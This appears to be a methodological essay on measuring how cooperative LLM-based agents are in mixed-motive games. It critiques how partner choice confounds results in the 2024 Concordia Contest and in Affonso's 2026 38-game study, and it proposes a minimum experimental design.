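The 2024 Concordia Contest controlled each agent's partners to try to isolate that agent's contribution. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 25 teams submitted final agents for five text-based environments, including price haggling, a labour strike and an alliance between villages. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the agent under test. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was outnumbered by background players with a fixed strategy, which tested whether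 it could adapt to their conventions.

All the agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the scaffolding. Since the background players were also the same, differences in visitor scores are reasonable evidence about the scaffolding, but not about language models in general. Resident scores are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how well copies of an agent work together.

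The organizers designed scenarios in which an agent needed to cooperate to do well, then scored each agent by its own returns. On a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score, the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

The final round shows how much a ranking can depend on partners. The five leading agents and the baseline played against one another:

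| Agent | Rating against background players (rank of 26) | Rating among the final six (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

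The agent that led the first stage came last in the second, below the baseline. Some of the reordering may be noise, because only 24 points separated first and fourth place in the first stage. Under the Elo system, which the ratings borrow from chess, a lead of that size means winning only about 53% of the time. The contest provides evidence that an agent did well with the organizers' background players, but not that it cooperates well with capable strangers.

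### What the 38-game study can attribute

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the ten cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates measure how often a model chose a cooperative action, so they describe individual agents more directly than an efficiency score does, although an agent's actions also depend on its partner's.

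In the study, sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, their own copies and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials planned for each combination. Nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once each. The 48-fold difference is therefore between models that faced different partners.

Comparisons within each design are fairer. Among the sixteen models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 56.8%, about 38 times that of GPT-5 Nano. Among the nine, rates ranged from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5%, a threefold difference. Both ranges are large enough to suggest real differences between models.

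The mixture of designs matters more for another of Affonso's findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 32 points less than Claude Opus 4.6, and Affonso considers this gap consistent with cooperation increasing with a model's capacity. But the two models played under different designs:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 68.5% |
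| Cooperation after the partner defected | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Share of these rounds in which the partner had just cooperated | 72% | 50% |

If Opus's partners had cooperated only half of the time and its responses had stayed the same, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first, compared with 37% for Haiku, narrowing the gap to 12 points. This adjustment is rough and may overcorrect, because a partner such as tit-for-tat cooperates partly in response to the model. Still, much of the apparent effect of capacity may come from the partners.

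The last round provides better evidence about individual models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6% and 56.9% in those rounds. Both played against the same fixed strategies, so their partners probably don't explain the difference. Matches against fixed strategies can't show whether two models would fail together because their conventions differ, but the matches among the sixteen models could. Affonso published the data, so other researchers can use those matches to estimate actor, partner and pair effects.

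### The minimum design for a claim about one agent

To claim that one agent is less cooperative than another, an evaluator needs at least the following:

- Both agents play the same partners, in the same games and in every role.
- The partners include some that follow different efficient conventions, one that adapts and one that holds firm.
- The partners do well with at least some other agents, so that their own failures don't count against the agent under test.
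- Each pairing plays enough games to separate a pair effect from noise.
- The results include each player's payoff and every improvement that either agent offered or refused.

To divide one pair's loss between its two agents, the evaluator also needs the four scores in the reference-agent table, for at least two references with different conventions. If the two agents rank differently with different references, the evaluator should attribute the loss to their combination.

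Dividing the shortfall reliably may take more games than expected. If each game either succeeds completely or fails, and about half succeed, 20 games per pairing give each score a standard error of 0.11. The part of the loss that appears only when the two agents meet depends on four such scores, so its standard error is 0.22, larger than the 0.2 in the example. With 100 games per pairing, that standard error falls to 0.10, which is just enough to distinguish 0.2 from zero.
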